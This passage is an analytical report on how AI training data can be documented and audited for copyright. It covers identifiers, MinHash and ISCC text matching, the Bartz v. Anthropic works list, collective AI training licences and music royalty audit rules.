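A survey of this kind can miss some copying. Busy lecturers may forget to fill in the form, and a winter survey will not record a text that they copy only in the autumn. The survey is also likely to miss rarely copied works. Suppose lecturers at three of 150 universities copy a certain article, and the survey covers 15 universities chosen at random. The chance that it includes any of the three is about 27 per cent, and even then it records the article only if someone copies it during the survey and reports it.

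Copyright Licensing New Zealand's *Knowing what is copied* reports that most collecting societies for text distribute fees on the basis of sample surveys. In New Zealand, most licensees are surveyed less than once every five years. A random sample can give each publisher roughly the right share of the money over many years and many articles, but an auditor can't use it to find out whether a particular university copied a particular article.

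Surveys can also stop while payments continue. Australian schools pay a flat A$13 a year for each student, but the pandemic ended the surveys there in March 2020. The Copyright Agency (2026), the Australian collecting society, reports that in May 2026 it and the schools' representatives were still working with the country's Copyright Tribunal on a replacement that would burden teachers less.

The Copyright Agency (2022) divided the fees from companies using sources that included publications its licensees said they valued, titles it had mentioned in its own marketing, and book sales. None of these three sources records what a company copied. The agency receives comprehensive reports from some licensees, such as media monitoring companies, which copy articles as their business. An AI developer is more like those companies than a school, because its software handles every file.

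### ISBN, ISSN and DOI

A full log would still need a way to name each text. Publishing has three main identifiers:

| Identifier | What it names |
|---|---|
| ISBN | One edition of a book in one format |
| ISSN | A journal, magazine or other serial as a whole |
| DOI | Usually one article, chapter or dataset, as its publisher registered it |

The hardback, paperback and ebook of a novel normally have three different ISBNs, even if the text is identical. A revised textbook also gets a new ISBN, so a difference in ISBN does not show whether the text differs. In music, the ISWC connects all the recordings of a song. An equivalent for writing, the International Standard Text Code, appeared in 2009, but publishers never widely adopted it.

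Articles are as hard to identify as books. If an auditor wants to find a virology paper in a training set, the journal's ISSN is too broad because it covers thousands of other papers. The paper's DOI identifies only the published version, and an earlier draft on a preprint server has its own DOI. A copy on somebody's website may include neither an ISSN nor a DOI, and a blog post that reproduces two pages of the methods section has no identifier for those pages. A developer could therefore truthfully report that the paper's DOI appears nowhere in its records even if it had trained on most of the text.

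### Matching text by its content

The simplest way to recognise a text that has no identifier is to compare ordinary file hashes, such as MD5. As with images, this finds only exact copies, so it will not match the EPUB and PDF versions of the same book.

To find near-copies, software breaks each text into short overlapping sequences of words. Consider "the patient recovered after the second dose" and "the patient recovered after the third dose". Each contains five sequences of three words. They share three of them ("the patient recovered", "patient recovered after" and "recovered after the"), and there are seven different sequences in total. The Jaccard similarity of two texts is the number of sequences they share divided by the number that occur in either:

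*J* = |*A* ∩ *B*| / |*A* ∪ *B*|

Here *J* is 3/7, or about 0.43. Changing one word has a large effect in such a short sentence, but in a whole book it would hardly alter the result.

Calculating *J* for every pair of documents in a large collection would take too long. MinHash, which Andrei Broder devised in the 1990s to find near-identical web pages, estimates *J* from a short summary of each document. A hash function turns each word sequence in a document into a number, and the software keeps only the smallest number. Each distinct sequence in a pair of documents is equally likely to produce the pair's smallest number, and both documents keep that number only if they share the sequence that produced it. The chance that their smallest numbers match is therefore *J*.

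The software repeats this with, for example, 100 different hash functions, so that 100 numbers represent each document. It then divides the numbers into *b* = 20 groups of *r* = 5, and treats two documents as a possible match if all five numbers agree in at least one group. The chance of agreement in a given group is *J*^*r*. The chance that no group agrees is (1 − *J*^*r*)^*b*, so the chance of detecting the pair is:

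1 − (1 − *J*^*r*)^*b*

For two documents with a similarity of 0.67, *J*^5 is about 0.135, and the chance of detection is about 94 per cent. The chance falls quickly for less similar texts.

| Similarity (*J*) | Chance of detection with *r* = 5, *b* = 20 |
|---|---|
| 0.8 | 99.96% |
| 0.67 | 94% |
| 0.5 | 47% |
| 0.3 | 5% |
| 0.1 | 0.02% |

The last row matters when looking for excerpts. If a web page contains one 30-page chapter of a 300-page book, every word sequence on the page comes from the book, but *J* is only about 0.1, so MinHash on whole documents will almost never find the match. The usual remedies are to summarise each page or chapter separately, or to measure what fraction of the shorter text appears in the longer one. Neither helps with translations and thorough paraphrases, because they share too few word sequences with the original.

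Developers already use MinHash to remove near-duplicates from web text, as Hugging Face did for its public FineWeb dataset in 2024. If they kept the summaries, they could answer membership queries for near-copies without handing over any text. A summary of 100 four-byte numbers takes up 400 bytes, so summaries of a billion documents would take up about 400 gigabytes. Developers would also have to record which copy they kept from each set of duplicates.

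The EU's feasibility study chose the International Standard Content Code (ISCC) for an opt-out register, and the International Organization for Standardization published the code as ISO 24138 in 2024. Its text part is a compressed form of MinHash. The reference software strips out spaces and punctuation, takes overlapping runs of 13 characters, and computes 64 minimum hash values from them. The standard 64-bit version keeps one bit of each value. Two texts' bits match wherever their minimum values match, and half the time by chance elsewhere, so the texts differ on average in 32 × (1 − *J*) bits, where *J* is their Jaccard similarity. A similarity of 0.9 gives about 3 differing bits, 0.67 gives about 11, and unrelated texts differ in about 32.

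A chapter and the book that contains it would differ in about 29 bits, which is hard to distinguish from the difference between unrelated texts. An owner who registered only the code for a whole book could not expect it to catch a pirated chapter. ISO 24138 specifies how to compute the code but not how many differing bits count as a match, so the code has no fixed error rate. Anyone running a register would have to choose a threshold and measure the errors on the sort of text that crawlers collect.

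### From seven million files to a list of works

*Bartz v. Anthropic* has produced the most detailed public example of turning an AI developer's files into a list of works. Three authors sued Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, for downloading books from pirate libraries. *Order on Class Certification* (2025), from the US District Court for the Northern District of California, describes three downloads. In early 2021, an Anthropic co-founder downloaded 196,640 books from the Books3 collection. In June 2021, he downloaded about five million files from Library Genesis (LibGen). In July 2022, the company added about two million files from the Pirate Library Mirror (PiLiMi), after comparing that library's holdings with its own to leave out duplicates.

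Anthropic also downloaded the catalogues of LibGen and PiLiMi. Each row of LibGen's catalogue gave a file's title, author, publisher, year, ISBN and MD5 hash. The authors' lawyers proposed to work from the catalogues. Anthropic objected that pirates' catalogues were unreliable and that some files might be empty, incomplete or mislabelled. Its expert had found 13,733 complaints about LibGen's entries over several years, or roughly one for every 400 books. The judge, William Alsup, took this to suggest an error rate below 1 per cent. Neither side's expert measured the true rate, which may be higher because people complain only about errors they notice.

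But some of the errors were easy to detect. Anyone could compute a file's MD5 hash and compare it with the hash in the catalogue to see whether the download was complete. For mislabelled books, the plaintiffs' expert, Ben Zhao, proposed matching the content. His software would split a known book into sentences, discard those with fewer than ten words, and compare hashes of the rest with hashes from Anthropic's files. It would also check whether the matches were spread through the file or bunched together, because bunched matches might mean that a different book was quoting the known one. Zhao found the plaintiffs' books this way, and Anthropic's expert identified no false matches, though the two disagreed about how much overlap should count as a match.

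Authors Alliance's *Bartz v. Anthropic* (2025) pointed out that this plan would be difficult in practice because somebody would need an electronic copy of every claimed book. Audio fingerprinting companies also need reference files, but record labels supply them in bulk, and authors suing over a download have no such arrangement.

Alsup allowed the case to proceed on behalf of all affected owners of books from LibGen and PiLiMi, but he left out Books3. That collection had no separate catalogue, and some of its filenames were as unhelpful as "math". It also had 1,284 empty files and about 3,750 incomplete ones. Anthropic had downloaded all three collections, so the difference in outcome came largely from the descriptions that accompanied the files.

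He then gave the lawyers about six weeks to produce a list of works. Anthropic handed over the seven million files. Anthropic Copyright Settlement's *Search Tips for Works List Lookup* and the court papers show how the lawyers used them:

1. They looked for an ISBN, or Amazon's equivalent, the ASIN, in the text of each file, in the pirate catalogues and in copyright registrations.
2. They looked up the ISBNs in commercial databases, chiefly Bowker and ISBNdb, to get the title, author and publisher, and checked some entries by hand.
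3. They searched the US Copyright Office's records for a matching registration.
4. They kept a book only if its owner had registered it within five years of publication, and either before Anthropic downloaded it or within three months of publication.
5. They removed duplicates and counted each registration number once.

The registration number solved the problem of multiple ISBNs, because a hardback and an ebook with the same text can share one registration. The lawyers avoided matching by title or author alone, which their *[Proposed] Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2026) called difficult, costly and prone to error.

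The Romance Studio's *Anthropic Settlement Portal Goes Live* summarises the settlement website's account of how the number shrank.

| Group | Approximate number |
|---|---|
| Files from LibGen and PiLiMi | 7 million |
| Duplicates among them | 3 million |
| Works in languages other than English, mostly without US registration | 2.5 million |
| Works in English | 1.5 million |
| Works on the final list | 482,460 |

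The list has about one entry for every 15 files. Most of the files left out were duplicates or books that did not meet the legal conditions, so this ratio is not a match rate. An auditor checking what Anthropic had collected would be more interested in the roughly four million distinct works than in the 482,460 whose owners could claim money.

The number of qualifying books the lawyers missed is unknown. Publishers' lawyers helped by spending weeks searching registrations and ISBNs. Susman Godfrey and Lieff Cabraser's *Supplemental Brief in Support of Motion for Preliminary Approval of Class Settlement* (2025) credits them with making the list about 20 per cent larger. If that is right, about a sixth of the final entries would have been missing without their help, which shows how much a first search can overlook. The two firms represented the authors, however, and had an interest in praising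 the result.

Some authors who looked up their books found an audiobook narrator among the names. The lookup tool had merged names from copyright registrations with names from ISBN databases, including the entries for audio editions, according to the Authors Guild's *Bartz v. Anthropic Settlement* (2025). Short stories and essays can be missing from the settlement's list even when the anthology containing them is on it, because an anthology's registration often covers only the selection and arrangement of the pieces.

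### Who claimed the books

Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle the class action, or about $3,000 a work before costs and fees. To find the copyright owners, the settlement administrator combined contact details from authors' groups, more than 170 publishers, Bowker, the Copyright Office and Amazon. It wrote to 594,945 possible claimants. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2026), the notices not returned as undeliverable covered 99.5 per cent of the works.

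Owners had claimed 54 per cent of the works on the list by 19 March 2026 and 91.3 per cent, or 440,490 works, by 16 April. The deadline was 30 March. Owners of 1,802 works validly opted out in time. Writer Beware's *Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026) cites estimates that participation in class actions averages below 10 per cent.

Money probably explains much of the response, since $3,000 is far more than most songs earn from a month of streaming. The list also included only books with an ISBN or ASIN and a timely registration, and these books have the best ownership records. The claims rate would almost certainly have been lower for the millions of works that these conditions excluded.

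Most of the listed books had both an author and a publisher with a claim to the money. For non-educational books, claimants could accept an equal split or rely on their contract. A court-appointed special master decides disputes that the administrator can't settle. The procedure resembles the one music societies use for conflicting claims, except that the special master's decision is final.

Anyone can search the list on the settlement website by title, author, publisher or ISBN to check whether a book was in part of Anthropic's holdings. The list exists because a court required it. Finding a book there is informative, but a book's absence is weak evidence that Anthropic didn't have it, because the owner may have registered it too late to qualify. Several owners objected that qualifying books were missing. The court overruled the objections without deciding whether they were right, because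 owners of unlisted books can still sue.

The list also doesn't show what any model was trained on. In the settlement, Anthropic stated that no part of the LibGen or PiLiMi datasets was in the training data of its commercially released language models. The US District Court for the Northern District of California had earlier described models performing worse after the company stopped training on books from pirate sources, but that description could refer to Books3 or to unreleased models. The list could be compiled without resolving this because the claims that went forward concerned the downloading.

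### The Google Books registry

An earlier settlement over books would have created a permanent register. Google began scanning library collections in 2004, and authors and publishers sued it the following year. In 2008 they settled for $125 million, including $34.5 million to set up a Book Rights Registry and cover related costs. Authors and publishers would have jointly run the registry, which would have looked for rights holders, kept a database of their claims, and paid them 63 per cent of what Google earned from selling access to the books.

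Judge Denny Chin rejected the settlement in March 2011. By then Google had scanned more than 12 million books. Unless the owners opted out, the settlement would have let Google sell many of these books in full, including those whose owners had never come forward. Chin thought that this went far beyond the dispute over scanning and that Congress should decide what to do about unclaimed books.

The Anthropic settlement avoids that objection by covering only past conduct and listed works, but this means its list will not be updated. The court required the parties to finalise the list by 15 September 2025, and there is no procedure for adding books that Anthropic acquires later. The Book Rights Registry would have kept growing, because owners would have registered to receive a share of continuing sales. Unlike the Global Repertoire Database, it would have had a steady income and given owners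 a reason to correct its records.

Without the settlement, Google did not have to pay for a registry. American courts later ruled that its scanning was fair use, which needs no permission, and the registry was never built. A fair use ruling also limited the Anthropic case. From 2024 the company bought and scanned printed books instead of downloading pirated copies. Alsup ruled that this scanning, and training on the books, was fair use, so he refused to let a class action over the scanned books proceed. Those books are probably a better guide than the pirated ones to what Anthropic's released models learned from, but the settlement did not require a list of them.

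## Licences for AI training and the records they require

A list of the books that Anthropic had downloaded was compiled only because of a lawsuit. A licence might require a developer to keep such a list from the start, because copyright owners can make record-keeping a condition of their permission. Since 2025, collecting societies in several countries have launched or announced licences for AI training, but they have published few detailed terms. Sweden's licence is the most fully described, and its reporting rules cover a model's outputs rather than its training data.

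### STIM's licence for music generators

The Swedish music society STIM launched its AI music licence in September 2025 with a "deliberately limited repertoire", according to CISAC's *STIM launches world's first collective AI music licence*. The first licensee was Songfox, a Stockholm start-up whose customers use AI to make covers and new songs, as Desmarais (2025) reported for Euronews.

Under STIM's *License for AI services*, a developer may analyse the structure, patterns and metadata of the licensed music to train a model. The developer's customers may then generate music and, in some cases, release it on streaming services. STIM normally licenses only works, so the developer must get permission for recordings from the recordings' owners. The first version of the licence also covers recordings from a selected catalogue, but later versions may not.

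The developer must hire an attribution provider that STIM has approved, such as Sureel. The provider estimates which recordings and works influenced the generated music, and how strongly. The developer then sends the results to STIM with identifiers such as the ISWC. STIM wants these analyses monthly at first so that it can evaluate attribution, which it describes to its members as "relatively new and untested". STIM was more confident in its launch statement, where it promised revenues that would be "auditable in real time".

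Estimates of what influenced an output can't replace a list of the training data. But STIM doesn't need that list to share out the training fee, because it divides the fee equally among all the works in the licence. If a developer pays 500,000 kronor for 10,000 works, each work earns 50 kronor, whether the developer trained on it ten times or discarded it as a duplicate. Errors in the training log therefore don't change songwriters' shares, so songwriters don't have the financial reason to check it that they have with streaming data, where it helps to get errors corrected.

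If attribution proves unreliable, STIM would instead divide the money from generated music according to how the developer used the works in its training data. Somebody would have to supply information about that use, but the published terms don't yet require it.

STIM requires developers to get a new licence for each new version of a model and for any further training. These licences would give an auditor a dated record of the versions that STIM knows about. Read literally, the rule would require a company that updates its model every month to get twelve licences a year. The usefulness of the record therefore depends on developers declaring small updates as well as large ones.

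STIM must also now keep a precise list of the works it can license for AI. Its members voted in 2026 to create a separate category of rights for AI, and STIM (2026) promises to license a work for AI only if its creator has approved that particular work. Creators can withhold approval and still have STIM monitor their rights, or they can manage their AI rights in another way. The announcement doesn't explain what happens if only some of a song's co-writers approve.

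Requiring approval for each work may keep the repertoire small. Ed Newton-Rex, who runs the non-profit Fairly Trained, told the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee about an opt-out scheme he once ran at an AI company, in which fewer than 10 per cent of those eligible opted out (*Corrected oral evidence*, 2025). Some missed the email, and others were unsure of the implications. Under STIM's opt-in scheme, songs would be left out when rightsholders failed to respond for the same reasons.

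### Licences for text

Britain's Copyright Licensing Agency (CLA) developed its Generative AI Training Licence with two of its member organisations. Publishers' Licensing Services (PLS) represents more than 4,500 publishers, and the Authors' Licensing and Collecting Society represents about 130,000 authors. Copyright owners have to opt in, and the licence covers only text.

CLA's *AI Training Licensing for Businesses* covers training a new model, fine-tuning an existing one, and retrieval-augmented generation, in which a system looks up documents to help it answer a question. CLA also offers an indemnity if a third party sues the licensee for infringement. Because the licence covers retrieval as well as training, an auditor could not assume that every licensee had trained a model on the licensed texts.

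CLA advertises "access" to published content, but it is unclear from its public description whether it supplies files. Reema Selhi of DACS, a British society for visual artists, told the Lords committee that collecting societies rarely store their members' works. Selhi distinguished a copyright licence, which gives permission, from a content deal, which supplies the material. A developer with permission alone must find its own copies, and might train on a preprint, a scan full of errors or an outdated edition of a licensed text.

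DACS and another artists' society, PICSEL, had not joined the CLA licence by December 2025. Before joining, they wanted to know where developers had found the pictures they used. The same image might appear on a book cover, inside the book and in a separate photograph of a gallery wall, and each source could involve different rights.

In the United States, the Copyright Clearance Center (CCC) added AI rights to its existing business licences in July 2024. These rights covered only companies' internal use of works in AI systems (CCC, 2024). Its planned AI Systems Training License would cover models for use outside the organisation that trains them. CCC's *Addressing Responsible AI with Voluntary Collective Licensing* describes this licence as one CCC "will be launching" and gives no terms on delivery, reporting or retraining.

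Denmark has gone further with an extended collective licence. The Ministry of Culture approved the scheme, run by the society Tekst & Node, on 8 December 2025 (Foged, 2026, *First extended collective licence approval for text and data mining*). It lets schools, companies and other institutions use literary works in AI tools for internal purposes, so it would not cover a laboratory training a public chatbot. Because the licence extends to works by non-members, no membership list can show every work it covers.

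Foged points out that a Danish owner may need to opt out twice to prevent such use, once from the copyright exception for text and data mining and once from the extended licence. Unless the owner opts out of the exception, users can mine the work without paying or reporting anything. If the owner opts out of only the exception, the work stays under the extended licence, which has fixed terms and gives the owner a share of the fees.

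The scope of the exception can therefore determine whether developers owe any report. The Nordic CMOs maintain in a joint position on generative AI that developers need licences for training, including collecting data and creating datasets. Viveca Still (2026), in *Licensing works for AI*, questions whether Nordic societies comply with European law when they sell licences for uses that an exception already permits. If courts read the exception broadly, developers could decline these licences and any record-keeping that came with them.

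### GEMA's ready-made dataset

The German music society GEMA sells a product, PLAI by GEMA, that combines sound files and metadata with the rights to both works and recordings. The first customer, Klangio, makes software that turns recordings into sheet music. GEMA reports that Klangio is training on a dataset of about 178,000 sound files, which is a little over a third of the number of recordings in Stable Audio Open's training set.

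GEMA assembled the product with five partners, including the production-music publishers Intervox and Sonoton, and can tailor the selection to each customer. Two customers could therefore hold different files under the same product name, so an auditor would need the list of files for a particular order. GEMA's announcement includes no rules on reporting or retraining.

The dataset is for tools that help musicians and whose output does not compete with the music used for training. That excludes song generators such as Suno, which GEMA was suing in Munich when the dataset launched. GEMA can document its deliveries to a transcription company very well, but those records do not show what the music generators in dispute were trained on.

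### Terms for websites

Really Simple Licensing (RSL) is a format for stating licence terms on a website so that software can read them. The RSL Technical Steering Committee (2025) published version 1.0 on 10 December 2025. A publisher can use RSL to allow search indexing but charge for AI training, or to set different terms for commercial and educational users. This gives publishers more choice than robots.txt, which can only admit or exclude a crawler.

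RSL Collective, the non-profit that maintains the RSL format, claims in its written evidence to the Lords committee, *The RSL 1.0 Standard*, that developers can use RSL to record their permissions and prove them in an audit. Comparing RSL with similar standards, it acknowledges that RSL cannot verify whether content is genuine or unaltered, and says that the ISCC, the fingerprint proposed for the European opt-out register, can. It does not credit the ISCC with providing audit trails.

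RSL records and ISCCs would work better together. If a publisher rewrote a news article an hour after a licensed crawler copied it, the RSL record could prove that the developer had permission to use that web address, but not which text the crawler copied. If the developer also stored an ISCC for each page, an auditor with a copy of the earlier version could check whether it was the one copied.

The RSL Collective also licenses content on its members' behalf. In *Collective Representation for the Internet*, it promises to track use, bill AI companies, audit their compliance and let publishers supply paywalled material in encrypted form. In November 2026 it became the Internet Licensing Collective (ILC), with support from more than 3,000 media brands, content owners and publishing platforms. According to its announcement, quoted by Schwartz (2026) in *The Internet Licensing Collective Pays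 Publisher For AI Usage*, the first commercial licensee was Yahoo Scout, an AI search tool.

Yahoo pays a blanket fee linked to revenue, according to *Yahoo becomes first licensee of 'Spotify-like' collective AI content licensing model* (Guaglione, 2026). The collective's co-founder, Doug Leeds, would not disclose the amount. A publisher's share depends on how Scout uses its content in answers. Using an article to check a fact might earn less than displaying detailed election results and crediting the source, according to an excerpt selected for Nieman Lab by Deck (2026).

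As with music streaming, the licensee can log every use, and each publisher has a reason to check the count. The log would help someone investigating a particular answer, but it would not show what the underlying model was trained on. Yahoo helped develop the RSL standard, so its decision to sign is only modest evidence that other AI companies will follow.

### Who has signed

The table compares the main schemes. "Unpublished" means that the licensor's public description gives no such terms.

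| Licence | How content reaches the licensee | What the licensee reports | Retraining | Named licensee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STIM | Structured data; details unpublished | Attribution analyses of generated music, with work identifiers | New licence | Songfox |
| CLA | Unpublished | Unpublished | Unpublished | None |
| CCC's training licence | Unpublished | Unpublished | Unpublished | None |
| PLAI by GEMA | Sound files with metadata | Unpublished | Unpublished | Klangio |
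| ILC, formerly RSL Collective | Crawling of websites; encrypted delivery of non-public material | Use in answers; details unpublished | Unpublished | Yahoo, for Scout |

By early December 2026, none of these bodies had announced a training licence with a leading AI laboratory. The named licensees were two small music companies and a search tool. Publishers' Licensing Services' conference report, *IPG Autumn Conference 2026*, called collective licensing "already a workable, scalable model" but did not name any buyers of the CLA licence.

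The broadest survey of collective AI licensing predates all of these agreements. In January 2025 Poland, which then held the presidency of the Council of the European Union, sent a questionnaire to member states' governments. Twenty-four answered, many with replies from their collecting societies. The Council's *Policy questionnaire on the Challenges facing Collective Management Organizations* (2025) reports that licensing for AI training "remains rare". The few agreements covered specific cases, such as creating a posthumous work with the rights holders' consent. Some societies reportedly licensed press articles for training.

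Most societies blamed developers' reluctance to negotiate. Developers reportedly relied on the text and data mining exception, argued that European copyright did not apply to training elsewhere, or denied using the works. They also refused to disclose their datasets, citing trade secrets. Societies have an interest in blaming developers, but the survey also found obstacles on the societies' side. Some had no mandate from their members to license AI training, and music societies often lacked the rights to recordings, which labels preferred to license themselves.

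The societies also had no established way to set a price. Respondents suggested a share of the AI provider's net revenue (30 per cent in one example), a flat rate, or a fee based on the size of the repertoire. Nearly all agreed that they could not value the works until developers disclosed which ones they had used and how.

Licensing can't easily supply the missing training record, because the societies want much of it before they agree a licence. DACS and PICSEL are in the same position with images. A society could avoid the problem by licensing only future training on files that it delivers, as GEMA does, but it would not learn what the developer had already used.

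In Australia, APRA AMCOS, which licenses songwriters' rights, told a parliamentary committee that no major AI platform had asked to license copyright material there in four years. The society would know about requests made to it, but not necessarily about private approaches to other owners. The statement also doesn't show whether the platforms trained on Australian works without asking.

Large developers do pay for content elsewhere, usually through direct deals. Davies (2026) reports in *Condé Nast strikes AI licensing deal with Meta* that Meta signed a multi-year agreement with the magazine publisher Condé Nast. Tobitt (2026), in *Who's suing AI and who's signing latest*, lists the British newspaper publisher Reach and the broadcaster CNN among Google's AI news partners. PLS cites $3.2 billion in known AI data licensing revenue since 2023.

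Newton-Rex told the Lords committee that developers typically buy licences to get material they can't find online or to avoid being sued. Newton-Rex thinks music companies license more than most because record labels have a reputation for suing successfully. DACS has a collection of about 200,000 images, some of them exclusive, but no AI company has wanted to pay for it. Selhi suspects that AI companies expect to find similar pictures elsewhere for free. When DACS offered copyright licences to image-generation companies, many replied that they would wait for the British government to decide its policy.

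Artists seem more willing than developers to agree licences for AI training. In a DACS survey of 1,000 artists, 84 per cent said they would license their works for AI if they were paid. Newton-Rex, who campaigns for creators' rights, therefore sees developers' lack of interest as the main obstacle. If he is right, better databases and fingerprints won't persuade many more developers to buy licences from collecting societies unless the law or the threat of a lawsuit makes it worthwhile.

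The Media Copilot's *What 99 AI licensing deals reveal about the future of publishing* (2026) reports that training is becoming less common in the direct deals tracked by the analyst Rob Kelly. If buyers now mainly want current articles to use in AI-generated answers, a growing licensing market could produce detailed reports on retrieval but very few on training.

### What delivered files can document

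When a society or publisher supplies the files, it can identify the works before training begins, whereas the Mechanical Licensing Collective has to work out which song a recording contains after a streaming service has played it. The supplier can attach the ISRC, the ISWC and the owners' names to each file, and compute a fingerprint from a clean copy. It can also record the exact version delivered, to distinguish the studio recording of Ana's song from the concert recording.

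The supplier could create a useful record by giving the developer a list with an ordinary file hash for each item. The developer would compute the hashes again on receipt, and a match would confirm that both sides had the same files. If each kept a copy of the list, neither could later alter it without the other being able to detect the change. An auditor could then check whether a particular recording was in the delivery without listening to the whole catalogue. None of the five schemes in the table has published a requirement to keep such a list, but GEMA already supplies the files and metadata needed to make one.

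A delivery list records the files a developer received, which may differ from those it trained on. Suppose a music company receives 178,000 files, rejects 20,000 for poor sound quality, and trains on the other 158,000 along with 600,000 recordings from the web. Even an accurate delivery list would include 20,000 files the company did not use and omit 600,000 recordings it did, so it would cover only about a fifth of the 758,000 recordings in the training set.

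The developer's own logs of filtering and training runs would have to supply the missing information. They would also need to cover all material from other sources, including any other copies of the licensed songs. If a licence ended and the developer deleted the delivered file, a copy from the web might remain in the dataset under another name.

The gap is especially large when a company fine-tunes another developer's model. For example, a hospital supplier might license 5,000 medical articles through CLA and use them to fine-tune an existing language model. The supplier could document every article and still know almost nothing about the billions of web pages used to pre-train the model, and its licence for the articles gives it no right to ask the original developer about those pages.

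Delivery lists are most useful when a developer claims to have trained only on licensed material. An auditor could collect the lists from all the named suppliers, remove duplicates and compare them with the files that the training software actually read. The developer would have to explain any file that was on none of the lists, which might be a recording it had made itself or one it had copied from a website. The auditor would need access to the developer's systems to find such files, because the suppliers' lists alone would not show them.

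## Audits of licensees and access to the findings

An auditor needs access to a developer's systems to compare suppliers' lists with the files the developer actually used. Music licensing offers a precedent. Streaming services and web radio stations pay royalties based on their own reports, and the bodies that collect the royalties may send accountants to check those reports.

### The right to send in an accountant

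In the United States, SoundExchange collects royalties for recordings from web radio, and the Mechanical Licensing Collective (MLC) collects royalties for songs from streaming services. Both have a legal right to audit the companies that pay them. eCFR's *Title 37*, the government's online copyright regulations, contains the web radio terms for 2021 to 2025. The Copyright Royalty Board, whose judges set those terms, kept the audit rules for college stations until 2030 in its *Determination of Rates and Terms for Digital Performance of Sound Recordings* (2026). The MLC's *DSP Audits* explains the rules for streaming services.

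| | SoundExchange (web radio) | MLC (streaming) |
|---|---|---|
| How often | Once a year for each licensee | Once in any three calendar years |
| Period covered | Any of the previous three calendar years, each only once | Up to three previous calendar years, each only once |
| Auditor | Independent certified public accountant, not paid by results | Independent certified public accountant with experience of music royalty audits |
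| Public notice | Within 30 days | Within 45 days |
| Who pays for the audit | SoundExchange, unless the licensee underpaid by 10 per cent or more | The streaming services, through their annual charge |
| If the licensee paid too much | No refund unless both sides agree | Credit to the service, taken back from the members who received the money |

The accountant can ask for records that other companies hold, and the licensee must make commercially reasonable efforts to obtain them. For an AI developer, these records might include a data supplier's delivery lists. Under the web radio rules, the accountant must discuss draft findings with the licensee before sending SoundExchange a written report, unless there is reason to suspect fraud. A licensee that underpaid owes the difference with interest of up to 1.5 per cent a month.

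Web radio services must keep their payment records for at least three calendar years. College stations must also keep the server logs that support their reports, or tell their hosting company to keep them. A station with no more than 80,000 listener-hours a month, or about 110 listeners on average, can pay $100 a year instead of reporting which songs it played. One with up to 160,000 can report only two weeks in each quarter. These exemptions make sense for royalties because a small station owes very little. They would suit safety audits less well, since a model with few users may have trained on the same hazardous text as a popular one.

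Owners can also audit the collecting bodies. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Audit Notices Under the Music Modernization Act* lists four notices from owners who wanted to check the MLC's payments, including the Songwriters Guild of America. In another, 500Degreez Entertainment asks for records from January 2018, before the MLC existed. The office posts the notices without routinely checking whether they are valid.

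Outsiders have no such right. Under the web radio rules, a licensee's statements of account are confidential, including the royalties it paid and the number of plays. SoundExchange may show them only to:

- its own staff and contractors who handle royalties;
- the accountants and outside lawyers who check payments;
- the owners and performers whose recordings the service used, and their agents;
- lawyers and other agents in certain copyright proceedings, under a protective order.

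SoundExchange may use the information only to collect and distribute royalties, or for closely related work, so it cannot give the figures to a safety researcher.

### What outsiders learn from the audits

In January 2024 the MLC gave notice of audits to 49 services, including Amazon, Apple, Google and Spotify, to preserve its right to check the years 2021 to 2023. A notice therefore does not prove that an accountant examined the books. The next audits of the same services cannot begin until 2027. A mistake one of them made in January 2024 could go unexamined for three years, and an AI developer might replace its model several times in that period.

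The MLC has more recently targeted much smaller companies. In December 2025 it notified CheckTheVolume.com, MedRhythms and Music Health of audits, according to the U.S. Copyright Office (2026). The MLC had already terminated Music Health's licence that year.

The MLC has promised to tell its members the results of its audits and to mark any recovered money on their royalty statements, Music Connection reported. The MLC has no deadline for finishing the audits. The Copyright Office's public list shows that the MLC planned to audit Spotify, but it does not include results, such as whether Spotify had paid the right amount.

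The rule against auditing the same year twice can keep an auditor from properly checking a later payment that depends on old records. The Digital Licensee Coordinator (2022), which represents the streaming services, wrote to the Copyright Office about a proposed amendment that would let an accountant return to records from an earlier audit if they related to a different payment. AI audits would need a similar exception because developers reuse data. An auditor who had inspected a web crawl for one model would need to be able to inspect it again when the developer trained the next model on it.

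### Three disputes over royalties

Disputes become public when they reach court. SoundExchange sued the satellite and internet radio company Sirius XM for more than $150 million, accusing it of shifting revenue between its satellite and web services to reduce what it owed. Sirius XM denied any liability in its *Answer* (2024).

On 7 August 2025 the court dismissed the complaint without resolving the royalty dispute, because the Copyright Act gave SoundExchange no right to sue, as Wilson Sonsini's *District Court Finds SoundExchange Lacks Standing to Sue for Unpaid Royalties* (2025) explains. The ruling surprised some copyright lawyers, according to Bloomberg Law's *Sirius XM Win Erodes SoundExchange Copyright Enforcement Arsenal* (2025). SoundExchange appealed that September. It argued that Congress gave it enforcement power, which must include the right to sue, and put the total underpayment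 at over $400 million, Complete Music Update (2025) reported. Wood (2026) agrees in the law journal note *Chopped and Screwed* that SoundExchange needs effective enforcement tools, and proposes ways for courts or Congress to provide them.

SoundExchange can still audit licensees. In December 2025 the royalty judges published its notices to audit Sirius XM and other licensees for 2022 to 2024, according to PolicyRisk's *Copyright Board Targets SiriusXM, Pandora for Royalty Audits* (2025). If the ruling stands, an audit could show that Sirius XM owes money that SoundExchange has no way to sue for. A right to inspect an AI developer's records could be equally weak if nobody had the power to act on the findings.

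The MLC's case against Spotify began with audiobooks. After Spotify added 15 hours of audiobooks a month to its Premium plans, it began reporting them as bundles. Federal rules allow a service to attribute part of a bundle's price to the other product before it calculates music royalties. If a subscriber pays $12 and the service attributes $4 to audiobooks, the royalty calculation starts from $8, even if the subscriber plays the same songs as before. (These amounts are only an illustration.)

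The MLC sued Spotify in May 2024. Judge Analisa Torres ruled in January 2025 that Premium qualifies as a bundle, but later let the MLC amend its complaint. The MLC now argues that Spotify manipulated the price of its audiobook plan to reduce royalties, according to Bloomberg Law's *Spotify Faces Refreshed Suit Over Royalty Math After Bundle Win* (2025). Hypebot's *Spotify and The MLC Both Score Wins in Latest Royalty Ruling* reports that on 1 September 2026 Torres refused to let the MLC appeal the bundle ruling before the rest of the case ends, but also threw out Spotify's defence that the MLC had unfairly singled it out.

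The dispute with Spotify is about the value of a subscription, so a perfect list of the songs people played would not settle it. A ruling on the price of audiobooks would also provide no information about the songs.

The MLC's dispute with Pandora is closer to the disputes between copyright owners and AI developers over training data, because it is also about whether a licence applies at all. Music Business Worldwide reports that the two sides disagree about whether Pandora's free, advertising-funded radio counts as an "interactive service". If it does, Pandora owes mechanical royalties for it.

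### Inspecting training data under a court order

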